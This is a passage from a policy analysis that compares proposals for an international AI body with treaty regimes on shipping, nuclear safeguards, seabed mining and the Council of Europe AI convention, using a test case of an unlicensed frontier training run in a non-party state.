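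Defenders reply that members agreed to the procedure when they joined, often with their parliament's approval, and that each can still refuse. A country that doesn't object may also have made a deliberate decision. Britain used the ten months to review the health amendments across government and then let them take effect, according to an answer published by the UK Parliament. A country can also still put the changes to its legislature. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* explains that Germany's constitution required legislation to approve the amendments. Germany rejected them in the meantime. A state can withdraw a rejection at any time, and Germany was no longer among the rejecting states in the WHO's later count.

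The reply is convincing for the kinds of change that a parliament could foresee when it approved the treaty. It is much weaker for a new kind of duty, and the delegations that consider mandatory payments outside the scope of the shipping annex are making a legal version of this objection. Lowering a threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP to keep pace with better algorithms seems foreseeable, but lowering it to 10²¹ could bring in universities and small firms that no legislature had expected to regulate.

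Drafters could therefore limit tacit acceptance to changes within an agreed range, such as a tenfold cut per year, and require ratification for anything larger. But the faster the threshold has to change, the less time legislatures have to consider each change. A three-month window would suit the pace of algorithmic progress much better than it would suit Germany's legislative process. Countries in Germany's position might reject every change as a precaution, which would again leave the body with several thresholds in force at once.

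### The test case at the point of sale

Models don't have to pass through anything like a port, so a "no more favourable treatment" rule would have to apply where the company sells access. State D would prohibit the sale of any model trained above the threshold without the body's licence, wherever it was trained. State B would still not be bound, and its data centre could keep running.

D would act only after the 29-day run, but the company would know the rule in advance. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million. The company might accept losing access to D if D is a small market, but it would have a much stronger reason to ask for a licence before starting the run if all three parties applied the rule.

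D's inspectors would have a harder job than port inspectors, who can board a ship and test its fuel, because they could not tell from a finished model how much compute went into it. D would probably have to bar the sale unless the company produced reliable records from the data centre, and B could refuse to let anyone verify them. If B refused, its data centres would lose the customers who sell to the parties, which gives B a reason to admit inspectors without joining.

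The rule fails if the company doesn't need to sell. A merchant ship has to keep returning to port, but before any sale, a developer can use a model privately for research or someone can steal it.

It would be more effective against a member that objected to a lower threshold. Suppose the parties move to 10²⁴ FLOP and A objects in time. A's companies could then train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at home without a licence, but if the treaty copied MARPOL's treatment of objectors, they could not sell access to it in C or D.

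## Nuclear safeguards: access to supplies in return for inspection

Port inspectors can apply a shipping rule to countries outside the agreement because those countries' ships have to call at their ports. Countries that export nuclear technology have similar leverage over outsiders, and they can use it before anyone has done anything dangerous. A country that wants to buy a reactor, or uranium to fuel one, usually has to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first. Several proposals for an AI body would copy this arrangement, with advanced chips in place of uranium.

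### How states consent to inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which means it accounts for nuclear material and sends inspectors to check that governments don't divert it to weapons. According to NTI, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, safeguards began in the 1950s as conditions in particular supply deals. A buyer agreed to inspections only of what it had bought.

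The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, made the duty much broader for most of its parties. It recognises as nuclear powers the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other party gives up nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, the treaty promises it access to peaceful nuclear technology.

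A state without nuclear weapons therefore can't join the NPT and opt out of inspections. But inspections start only once the state has its own agreement with the IAEA in force. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists three parties that still had none at the end of 2025: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia.

| Form of consent | States | What inspectors may check |
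|---|---|---|
| IAEA membership | 181 | Nothing by itself |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | 182 | All nuclear material in the state |
| Voluntary offer | The 5 nuclear powers | Facilities the IAEA selects from a list the state provides |
| Agreement on particular items | 3 (India, Israel, Pakistan) | Only the listed facilities, equipment or material |
| Additional Protocol | 144, including the 5 nuclear powers and India in narrower versions | More activities, and places the state has not declared |

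The membership figure comes from CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026), and the Additional Protocol total comes from the IAEA. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported the agency's findings for 2025.

The five nuclear powers have no duty under the NPT to accept inspection. The United States and Britain first offered to accept it in 1967, because West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries feared that inspections would burden only their own nuclear companies. The offers are easy to withdraw in part. For 2025 the IAEA could conclude only that material at the selected facilities had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn from safeguards by the state, as its agreement allows.

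Until the 1990s, inspectors under comprehensive agreements mostly checked what a state had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while under safeguards. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which a state accepts separately. The state must then report more, including its uranium mines and any factories that make centrifuge parts, and let inspectors visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice.

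The Protocol affects how much the IAEA can conclude. For 2025, it found that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of the 138 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol. For the other 63, whose evaluations were still under way, and for 32 states without a Protocol, it could conclude only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use.

Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, 138 (76%) have opted in to the Protocol. That is far above the rate Galbraith found for the World Court's opt-in clauses, so an opt-in rule does not always lead to low acceptance. Accepting the Protocol helps to clear a state of suspicion and makes suppliers more willing to sell it sensitive technology. Other governments also keep urging states to accept it. The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, calls the two agreements together "the current verification standard" and wants every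 state to accept both. But reaching 76% took almost three decades, and Iran is one of the states with no Protocol in force.

### Outsiders and the exemption for India

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not confirm this. They are nevertheless members of the IAEA and can serve on the board that oversees its inspectors. They accept inspection of particular facilities, mostly because a foreign supplier made it a condition of sale. In Israel, for example, inspectors visit a small research reactor that the United States supplied, but they have no access to the reactor at Dimona, the centre of Israel's weapons programme.

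In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common export conditions. At first the group required safeguards only on the goods its members sold. In 1992 it began requiring buyers outside the five nuclear powers to put all their nuclear material under safeguards, with few exceptions, which India could not do while keeping its weapons.

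Like port inspections, the condition was compatible with Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, because each supplier decided only what could leave its own territory.

The restrictions hurt India, which has little good uranium, and by 2008 many of its reactors were running far below capacity for lack of fuel. But India had built its own reactors and tested more weapons in 1998, and it still refused to join the NPT. The suppliers relented first, on September 6, 2008, when the group exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards after heavy US lobbying. India had promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, place 14 of its 22 existing and planned reactors under inspection, accept an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on tests.

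Supporters, including Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, argued that the deal would bring more of India's reactors under inspection than decades of exclusion had. Critics replied that India could now run its power stations on imported uranium and save its own for weapons. They also objected that India was getting what other countries had obtained only by giving up nuclear weapons. Pakistan asked for a similar deal and did not get one, though China kept building reactors there and said an earlier agreement covered them.

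The unfairness to parties seems the more serious problem for an AI treaty. A state with a large market would have reason to stay out and wait for better terms, and smaller states that had already joined would see that they had accepted worse terms to get the same chips.

### North Korea's withdrawal

Article X of the NPT lets a party leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must describe these events and give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. A comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state remains a party to the NPT, so leaving also ends the duty to admit inspectors under that agreement.

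North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on March 12, 1993, after the IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it suspected nuclear waste was hidden. Following talks with the United States, North Korea suspended the notice on June 11, one day before it would have taken effect. On January 10, 2003, it announced that it was leaving almost immediately, saying that only one day of the old notice period remained.

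Lawyers still disagree about whether North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT was valid. Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a state may revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect. If North Korea's suspension of its notice in 1993 counted as a revocation, it had to start a new three-month notice period. Some lawyers also doubt that its complaints about US hostility and IAEA bias met the test in Article X of the NPT, or that a state can leave the treaty to escape responsibility for an earlier breach. However, the treaty gives nobody the power to reject a party's reasons for leaving, and even a new notice period would have ended in April 2003. The parties have avoided deciding the question, so some sources count 190 members of the NPT and others 191.

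The argument about notice makes little practical difference after more than 20 years. The larger problem is that a state can acquire nuclear technology and expertise while it is a party to the NPT, then withdraw and keep both. The Security Council took no action over North Korea's withdrawal. It first imposed sanctions in 2006, after the country had tested missiles and a nuclear device. Safeguards on particular supplied items are harder to escape by withdrawing, because they generally continue as long as the state has the items, whether or not it belongs to the NPT.

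A state can also remain a party but keep inspectors out. Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026) quotes the agency's view that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances". A year after the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, inspections had not fully resumed.

### The test-ban treaty's 44 required ratifications

The five nuclear powers and 66 other states signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on September 24, 1996, but it is still not in force. Article XIV requires ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the US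 failure to ratify.

Negotiators wanted the rule because no government would give up testing while a rival could continue. Britain, China and Russia in particular wanted to be sure that the treaty would bind India, Pakistan and Israel. India objected that the rule pressured it to accept a treaty it had rejected, and it blocked the text at the negotiating conference, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly. The rule lets each of the 44 states block the treaty's obligations for every other state as well as for itself.

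The treaty has had some effect even though it is not in force. A preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and by the end of 2025 North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century. But on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force, and for now national policy is the main restraint on testing. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the resumption of US nuclear weapons testing, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026).

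The NPT could enter into force once the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it. France and China did not join until 1992, but the treaty operated without them. If an AI treaty had to wait for every state with a large data centre, state B in the test case could block it by not ratifying. The drafters could instead name only the United States and China as states that must ratify. Either could then block the treaty, but a treaty that lacked one of them would leave much of frontier training uncovered anyway.

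### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. They would work together with national regulation:

1. Each state requires its companies to give notice of frontier training runs. Later, its regulator could assess the risks and approve each run in advance. Large data centres report how their chips are used.
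2. The agency harmonises these national rules and monitors whether states apply them. It would begin with joint tests of models and only later try out audits and inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share the technology's benefits.
3. The chip agreement gives every advanced chip an identity number in a registry. Inspectors follow the chips from owner to owner and audit some at random.
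4. Only states whose regulation the agency has certified may import the most advanced chips. (Other proposals would restrict trade more widely on the same basis.)

States would formally opt in, but a state that stayed out would lose its supply of advanced chips. Companies would face the same choice at home, because a government could refuse to let a developer accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run unless the developer submitted to oversight.

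The inspections need not reveal a company's secrets. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the computation.

The agency could also be smaller than the IAEA, since Belfield expects frontier AI governance to focus on only five to ten companies. The IAEA has about 2,500 employees. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 inspections in the field, kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

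The whole plan assumes that the most capable models will continue to need enormous amounts of compute in a few places. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training over many sites. Algorithms are already improving fast enough to be a serious problem for the plan.

### Where chips differ from uranium

The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear goods. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. This is still broadly true in late 2026. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips used for AI, and three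 companies in South Korea and the United States supply nearly all the high-speed memory. A handful of governments could therefore impose a common condition on supply, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group needs 48 governments to agree.

Control over chip supplies gives little leverage over the two states that matter most, the United States and China. The United States designs most of the chips and is their largest user. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan are unlikely to refuse it supplies because they depend on it for their security. China designs its own AI chips and makes them with older machines, though it produces fewer and they perform less well. Export controls have slowed its progress but also given it a strong reason to build a complete supply chain, much as India built its own reactors after 1974. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the period in which chipmaking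 is concentrated enough for such controls to work is getting shorter.

Chips are also harder to safeguard than nuclear fuel. Most power reactors use uranium that would have to be enriched further to make a bomb, and inspectors can watch for that step. A chip that serves chatbot users can train a dangerous model the next day without any physical change. IAEA inspectors plan their work around a "significant quantity", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is roughly what a first bomb would need. An equivalent for the test case is 10,000 chips, which would take 29 days to reach the treaty's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. But even if inspectors confirmed that all 10,000 chips were in their racks, they would still have to find out what the chips had been computing.

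Researchers therefore want the hardware to produce evidence. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers compute one of the most promising places to check what developers do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which data centres install special-purpose verification hardware. A separate data centre that both sides have checked would then analyse the evidence without exposing private information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that reliable metering on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Counting from the paper's publication in April 2026, that would be between late 2031 and spring 2034. The paper also argues that the devices need only reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, because no device can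 resist every attack by a state.

The NPT's two classes of member fit AI even less well. The treaty's main purpose was to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, so it made sense to concentrate inspections on countries without them. Someone who mainly fears that terrorists or hostile states will obtain powerful AI could accept a similar division. But if the main danger is that a leading developer loses control of its own model, inspections are most needed in the United States and China, and a voluntary offer would let those two governments choose which data centres the inspectors saw.

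States without nuclear weapons also resent the division, because they accepted it partly in return for progress on disarmament. The last US-Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and France and China are adding warheads. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the NPT's review conference that year ended without an agreed outcome. The two before it ended the same way. Still, almost every party has stayed in the treaty, which suggests that states will tolerate unequal duties for a long time if they value what it gives them.

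### What US and Chinese experts have proposed

*Advancing human control of military AI*, published by the US think tank Brookings, concerns military uses of AI. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote it. Headlines in September 2026 described it as a proposal by US and Chinese experts for "nuclear-style safeguards" on AI, a phrase that suggests an inspectorate.

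According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons, and called for a military hotline for AI incidents. None of these measures would require data centre inspections or limit training runs, and neither government has publicly endorsed them.

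Other researchers have looked more directly at how the two countries could check each other's AI development. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, distinguish verification through oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, and say all three need more research and testing. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* considers an agreement under which each country would have to declare any training run above a set amount of compute on covered chips and let the other monitor it. Such a deal is plausible if both countries fear surprise and neither thinks a small lead would become a lasting monopoly, since a country that expected a lead to be decisive would have a strong reason to hide its largest run.

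Official talks have been much more modest. Before the September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of serious AI incidents. The US trade representative said that chip export controls were not part of the AI discussions, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. A Secure Chips Agreement would get its force from chip supplies, so leaving them out of the talks makes such an agreement unlikely soon.

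### The test case when C controls the chips

In the test case, state C supplies the chips for a data centre in B, a non-party. C could attach several conditions to the sale, modelled on those in the nuclear regime.

| C's condition | What B has to accept | Effect on the unlicensed run |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The run goes ahead without inspectors |
| Safeguards on these chips only | Inspection of this data centre | Inspectors can detect the run, but B's other data centres stay closed |
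| Full safeguards, as Belfield proposes | Certified regulation of all large training runs | B's regulator must stop the run, or B risks its supply of chips |
| An exemption like India's | Inspection of the data centres B lists as civilian | It depends on whether B lists this one |

All of these work only if C sets the condition before it ships the chips. Safeguards on the chips alone would be the easiest for B to accept, and the treaty could keep them in force for as long as B has the chips. Full safeguards would prevent B from moving the training run to another building, but they would be more demanding, so B might look for a supplier outside the treaty.

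Suppose B accepts safeguards on the chips and inspectors discover the run on its third day, which is realistic with access at 24 hours' notice. C could cancel the next shipment, but the 100,000 chips already in B would finish the run in another 26 days. A nuclear supplier has more leverage because most power reactors need new fuel every one to two years, whereas a chip needs only electricity and maintenance.

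C could make chips more like reactors by building into them a usage allowance that its regulator has to renew. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes such designs, in which small security blocks on the chip count down as it computes. If each renewal covered a week of computing, the run would need five and would stop within a week of C's refusal. No such chip is on sale, and many buyers would avoid one that a foreign government could switch off.

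The weakest point may be C's willingness to refuse the sale. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, C would lose a $3 billion order, while every country would benefit from the reduced risk. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding, and its members were able to exempt India once they all agreed. An AI treaty could instead legally bind C and every other party that supplies chips to the export condition, and require that the parties without a chip industry also approve any exemption.

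## Deep-sea mining: a company that applied through a non-party state

Export conditions put pressure on governments, but a company that can't get what it wants from one regulator may be able to apply to another. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wants to mine the Pacific floor, had subsidiaries that held exploration contracts from an international regulator. In 2025 it asked the United States, which has never joined that regulator, for permission to mine.

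### Contracts and sponsors

The seabed outside every country's jurisdiction, which lawyers call "the Area", makes up around 54% of the world's oceans, according to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026). Parts of it hold nodules rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declares the Area and its minerals the common heritage of mankind and puts the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, in charge of them.

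Under Article 153 of the Convention, a private company may explore or mine there only with a contract from the Authority and the sponsorship of a party. A sponsoring state vouches for the company and must supervise it. The company needs sponsorship from its home state and, if another state or its nationals control it, from that state too. Any state may refuse. The system therefore has three opt-in steps: a state joins the Convention, it agrees to sponsor a particular company, and the company signs a contract that binds the company directly.

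By July 2026 the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The Authority has never issued a contract for commercial mining, because its members have not finished the rules they have been working on since 2014.

### What a sponsoring state owes

In 2008 Naoero, then called Nauru, sponsored an application by Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI). The country later worried that an accident at sea could cost it more than it had, so it prompted the Authority's council to put three general questions to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The eleven judges answered unanimously in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011).

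The judges explained that sponsorship is meant to make treaty rules effective for companies. A sponsor's main duty is due diligence. It must do its utmost to make the company comply, but it does not guarantee that the company will. It must pass and enforce laws, and a contract with the company is not enough by itself. The standard is stricter for riskier activities, so mining requires closer supervision than exploration.

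A sponsor also has direct duties. It must help the Authority supervise the company, take precautions against plausible risks even if the science is incomplete, and let victims of pollution claim compensation in its courts. A company normally has to guarantee that it can promptly obey an emergency order from the Authority. If it hasn't given that guarantee, the sponsor must make it do so or help the Authority to act.

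A sponsor's liability is much narrower than its duties. The sponsor pays for damage by the company only if it failed in its own duty and someone proves that this failure caused the damage. If it met that duty, it owes nothing, even when the company can't pay in full. The judges rejected some states' argument that the sponsor should cover the shortfall, and suggested a trust fund instead. If two states sponsor the same company, a claimant can normally seek the full amount from either.

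The judges also held that rich and poor sponsoring states have the same general duties. They warned that otherwise companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get lighter regulation, and sponsoring states "of convenience" would spread.

The Metals Company's structure looks a lot like what the judges warned about. The parent is Canadian, but its subsidiaries NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML) hold their contracts through Naoero and Tonga, and Canada sponsors neither subsidiary. The rule about control did not require Canada's sponsorship, because the Authority has generally taken control to mean legal control by the state that registers a company, not ownership of its shares. Naoero has the same duties as a large country but far fewer officials to carry them out.

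### The application under US law

A 1980 US law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, allows the government to license mining beyond national jurisdiction. The law was a stopgap while governments negotiated the Convention, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Only US citizens and companies qualify, so The Metals Company announced on March 27, 2025 that it planned to apply through a US subsidiary, TMC USA. On April 24, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14285* (2025) directed the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the applications, to speed up its reviews. TMC USA applied five days later.

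In January 2026 NOAA began to accept combined applications for exploration and mining, and TMC USA submitted the first one the next day. It covers about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in the original application. Part of this area overlaps with NORI's and TOML's contract areas, as Legal 500 notes, so one corporate group is seeking rights to the same seabed from two regulators.

NOAA expects to decide by mid-December whether to certify the application. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) explains that certification would only move the application on to environmental review and another round of public comments, not grant a permit. Other companies are taking the same route. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026), based in Vancouver, announced on December 4 that NOAA had found its US subsidiary's application for an exploration licence complete.

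The United States offered The Metals Company a decision within a year or two, while the Authority had no mining permit to offer and more than 40 governments want a moratorium. Laxer regulation is too simple an explanation for the company's choice, because the US process requires an environmental impact statement and lets opponents sue. Conservation groups sued in September over a separate exploration application by TMC USA, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). An AI body that could only refuse or delay training runs would give developers a similar reason to look elsewhere.

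### How the Authority and other governments replied

The day after the company's announcement, the Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, told the council that any unilateral action would violate international law (Carvalho, 2025, *Announcement by The Metals Company*). Eos reported that China and Russia also condemned the company's move, although both generally support seabed mining.

The Authority can't stop NOAA from issuing a permit, but it has some power over NORI and TOML, whose contracts require them to comply with the Convention. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission opened an inquiry into possible breaches, largely because of the US application, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026).

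The two companies then sued the Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which hears claims from contractors as well as states. On July 18, 2026, the judges ordered the Authority to give the companies enough information about the inquiry to respond to it (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case*, 2026). The judges have not decided whether the companies broke their contracts.

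Later that month the council extended NORI's exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The 15-year contract dated from 2011, so the extension decision was probably the Authority's best chance to make the company choose between the two regulators. In an article on the *Greenpeace* page of the Czech site Ekolist.cz, Greenpeace accused the Authority of rewarding contempt for international law. However, the judges had just ordered the Authority to respect due process when it considered the extension, and a refusal before the inquiry ended might have broken that order.

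The sponsoring states could also have forced a choice, because a contractor must keep its sponsor for as long as it holds the contract. Naoero and Tonga were still sponsoring the companies in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*.

### Whether the seabed rules bind the United States

Carvalho (2025), in *Statement on the US Executive Order*, argued that no state may own any part of the Area or mine it outside the Convention, and that this prohibition binds even states that never ratified. On this view, the rule has become customary law, which Article 38 of the Vienna Convention recognizes can bind states outside a treaty. Most states have joined the Convention, which does not let its parties agree on exceptions to the common heritage principle. Perkins Coie notes that the United States has itself treated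 the Convention as a statement of customary law.

The US government claims the right to license seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). Defenders of this claim can cite Article 34, which protects non-parties. A state can also be exempt from a customary rule if it objected consistently while the rule was forming, and the United States has opposed the Convention's mining rules since the 1980s. But other governments revised those rules in 1994 largely to meet US objections, and the United States signed the revision without ratifying it, which makes its record of objection less consistent.

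Carvalho also pointed out that nobody had made a claim outside the Convention's regime for over three decades, but US licensing makes this weaker evidence than it sounds. The United States gave exploration licences to four mining consortia under its 1980 law, and two are still active, according to Fasken's *Navigating The Legal Depths Of Deep-Sea Mining* (2026).

The Authority has a strong case that no state can own the seabed, which even the 1980 US law accepts. It would find it harder to show that customary law obliges every state to work through the Authority, including a state that has no vote there and can't sponsor a company. But if mining is a freedom open to all, as the US argues, a US permit can't stop another state from licensing its own company to collect the same nodules.

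No international court has settled the question. The agenda for the Authority's assembly in July 2026 included a proposal to ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion on activities by non-parties, according to *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Such an opinion would not bind the United States.

The Convention could still affect the company's business, because its parties must not recognise rights to minerals taken outside its rules. PJ Media reports that The Metals Company is considering existing processing plants overseas as well as new ones in the United States. If it shipped nodules to a plant in a party's territory, that party's government would have to decide whether to let them in.

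### Why data centres are different

This case resembles Pearce's loophole, in which a developer trains a model where the rules are lax and profits from it elsewhere. In both, a company uses a state outside the regime but may still need businesses inside it. However, The Metals Company did not have to move its project, because the nodules are in the same place whichever government issues the permit, and a US subsidiary was enough to apply. A developer that moves its training has to find chips and electricity in the new country, though one that already rents data centres in several countries could switch quickly.

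The analogy fails on territory. The United States has to defend licensing a company to mine seabed it does not own, but the data centre in the test case is on State B's own territory. An AI body therefore could not plausibly use the Authority's main argument for binding outsiders, which is that the seabed is the common heritage of mankind.

A training run on B's territory is also easier to stop if B agrees, while stopping an unauthorised mining ship could require a naval operation far from land. The parties would therefore gain more from B's cooperation than from winning an argument about customary international law.

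One customary rule might still apply to B. The ITLOS opinion cites a World Court judgment holding that general international law requires an environmental assessment of industrial projects that risk significant harm across borders. No court has extended this rule from pollution to AI. If it did apply to AI, B would have to assess the run's risks before allowing it, but could then let the run go ahead.

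### The test case with a sponsorship rule

Suppose the AI treaty requires a company to have both a licence from the new body and sponsorship from its home state for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The company from state A has asked for neither and is training in state B.

If the treaty copied the seabed rules too closely, A might have no obligations. Under the 2011 opinion, the duty to ensure compliance falls on sponsoring states, on the assumption that no company can operate in the Area without a sponsor. TMC USA has no sponsor, so it is unclear from the opinion what Canada owes as the parent company's home state. An AI treaty could close this gap by basing A's duty on nationality and control instead of sponsorship.

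| What the company does | A's duty if it depends on sponsorship | A's duty if it depends on nationality or control |
|---|---|---|
| Gets A's sponsorship, then breaks the licence | Due diligence | Due diligence |
| Trains in B without asking (the test case) | Probably none | Due diligence |
| Trains through a subsidiary incorporated in B | Probably none | Due diligence, if control includes ownership |
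| Moves the parent company to B | None | None, unless A or its nationals still control it |

Due diligence would require A to forbid its companies from carrying out unlicensed runs anywhere, make them report planned runs, and punish violations. The penalties would have to be serious, because a company spending $140 million on the run, as estimated earlier, might treat a $1 million fine as a minor cost. But A would not break the treaty just because the run finished, since it can't send inspectors into B and is only required to do its best to prevent the run.

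A could do more before a run starts. It could refuse to sponsor runs in any country that keeps the body's inspectors out. It could also copy the seabed rule on emergency orders and make the company prove that it can halt training within hours. That would suit a 29-day run much better than a court case, but it would only work on companies that apply.

Liability would add little pressure on A. If the model later caused damage and A had enforced adequate laws, the victims could claim only from the company, which might not have enough money. A fund that developers had to pay into could cover part of the shortfall. If A had not enforced adequate laws, the victims would still have to prove that this failure caused the damage, which would be difficult if the company could have trained the same model in B.

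## What existing AI agreements let states and companies choose

The seabed treaty requires a sponsoring state to supervise its companies. The first binding treaty on AI also works through states, but it lets each state decide whether the treaty's duties apply to private companies. Other AI arrangements leave that choice to the companies. The European Union ties its rules to the sale of a model.

### The Council of Europe convention

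The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on September 5, 2024. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law by applying general principles, such as transparency and accountability, and by giving people remedies when an AI system violates their rights.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty is open to the organisation's 46 member states, the EU and the 11 non-member states that helped draft it. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) lists the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel among the 11. China and India did not help draft the treaty, so they would need an invitation, which the Council of Europe can issue only after the treaty enters into force and only if every party consents (Article 31).

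Article 3 requires each party to apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and file a declaration of how it will do so. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". It may change its declaration at any time.

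A party has to pick one of the two answers, so there is no default as there would be with an opt-in or opt-out. Inertia therefore matters less than it does for the World Court clauses. But "other appropriate measures" is vague enough that a government that wants to do little could choose it and point to laws it already has, which would be close to not opting in.

Article 3 also contains exemptions that no declaration can remove. A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, although it must still respect international law, including human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. A government that regards frontier AI as a strategic asset could try to claim one of these exemptions for a private training run.

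The exemption for research and development probably matters more for training. The treaty does not apply to AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. So even if a party applied all the treaty's duties to its companies, those duties would usually not cover a training run.

The treaty also contains no duties specific to frontier models. It has no compute threshold, licence or inspection, although the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says the negotiators drew on the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement in which governments warned about the risks of the most capable models. The closest provision, in Article 16, requires each party to assess for itself whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

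### How the choice about companies came about

*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis by Stoyanova, attributes the treaty's handling of public and private actors to the setting of its negotiation. The Council of Europe wanted countries outside Europe to join. The United States, supported by some other non-European states, favoured a treaty limited to public authorities, which each state could choose to extend to companies. The EU was about to regulate companies under its own AI Act and wanted the treaty to cover them too, and the declaration in Article 3 let both sides sign.

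Civil society groups objected that the compromise gave technology companies a way to avoid the rules, and also criticised the national-security exemption. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, warned in March 2024 that the draft's provisions were so general that countries would apply them differently.

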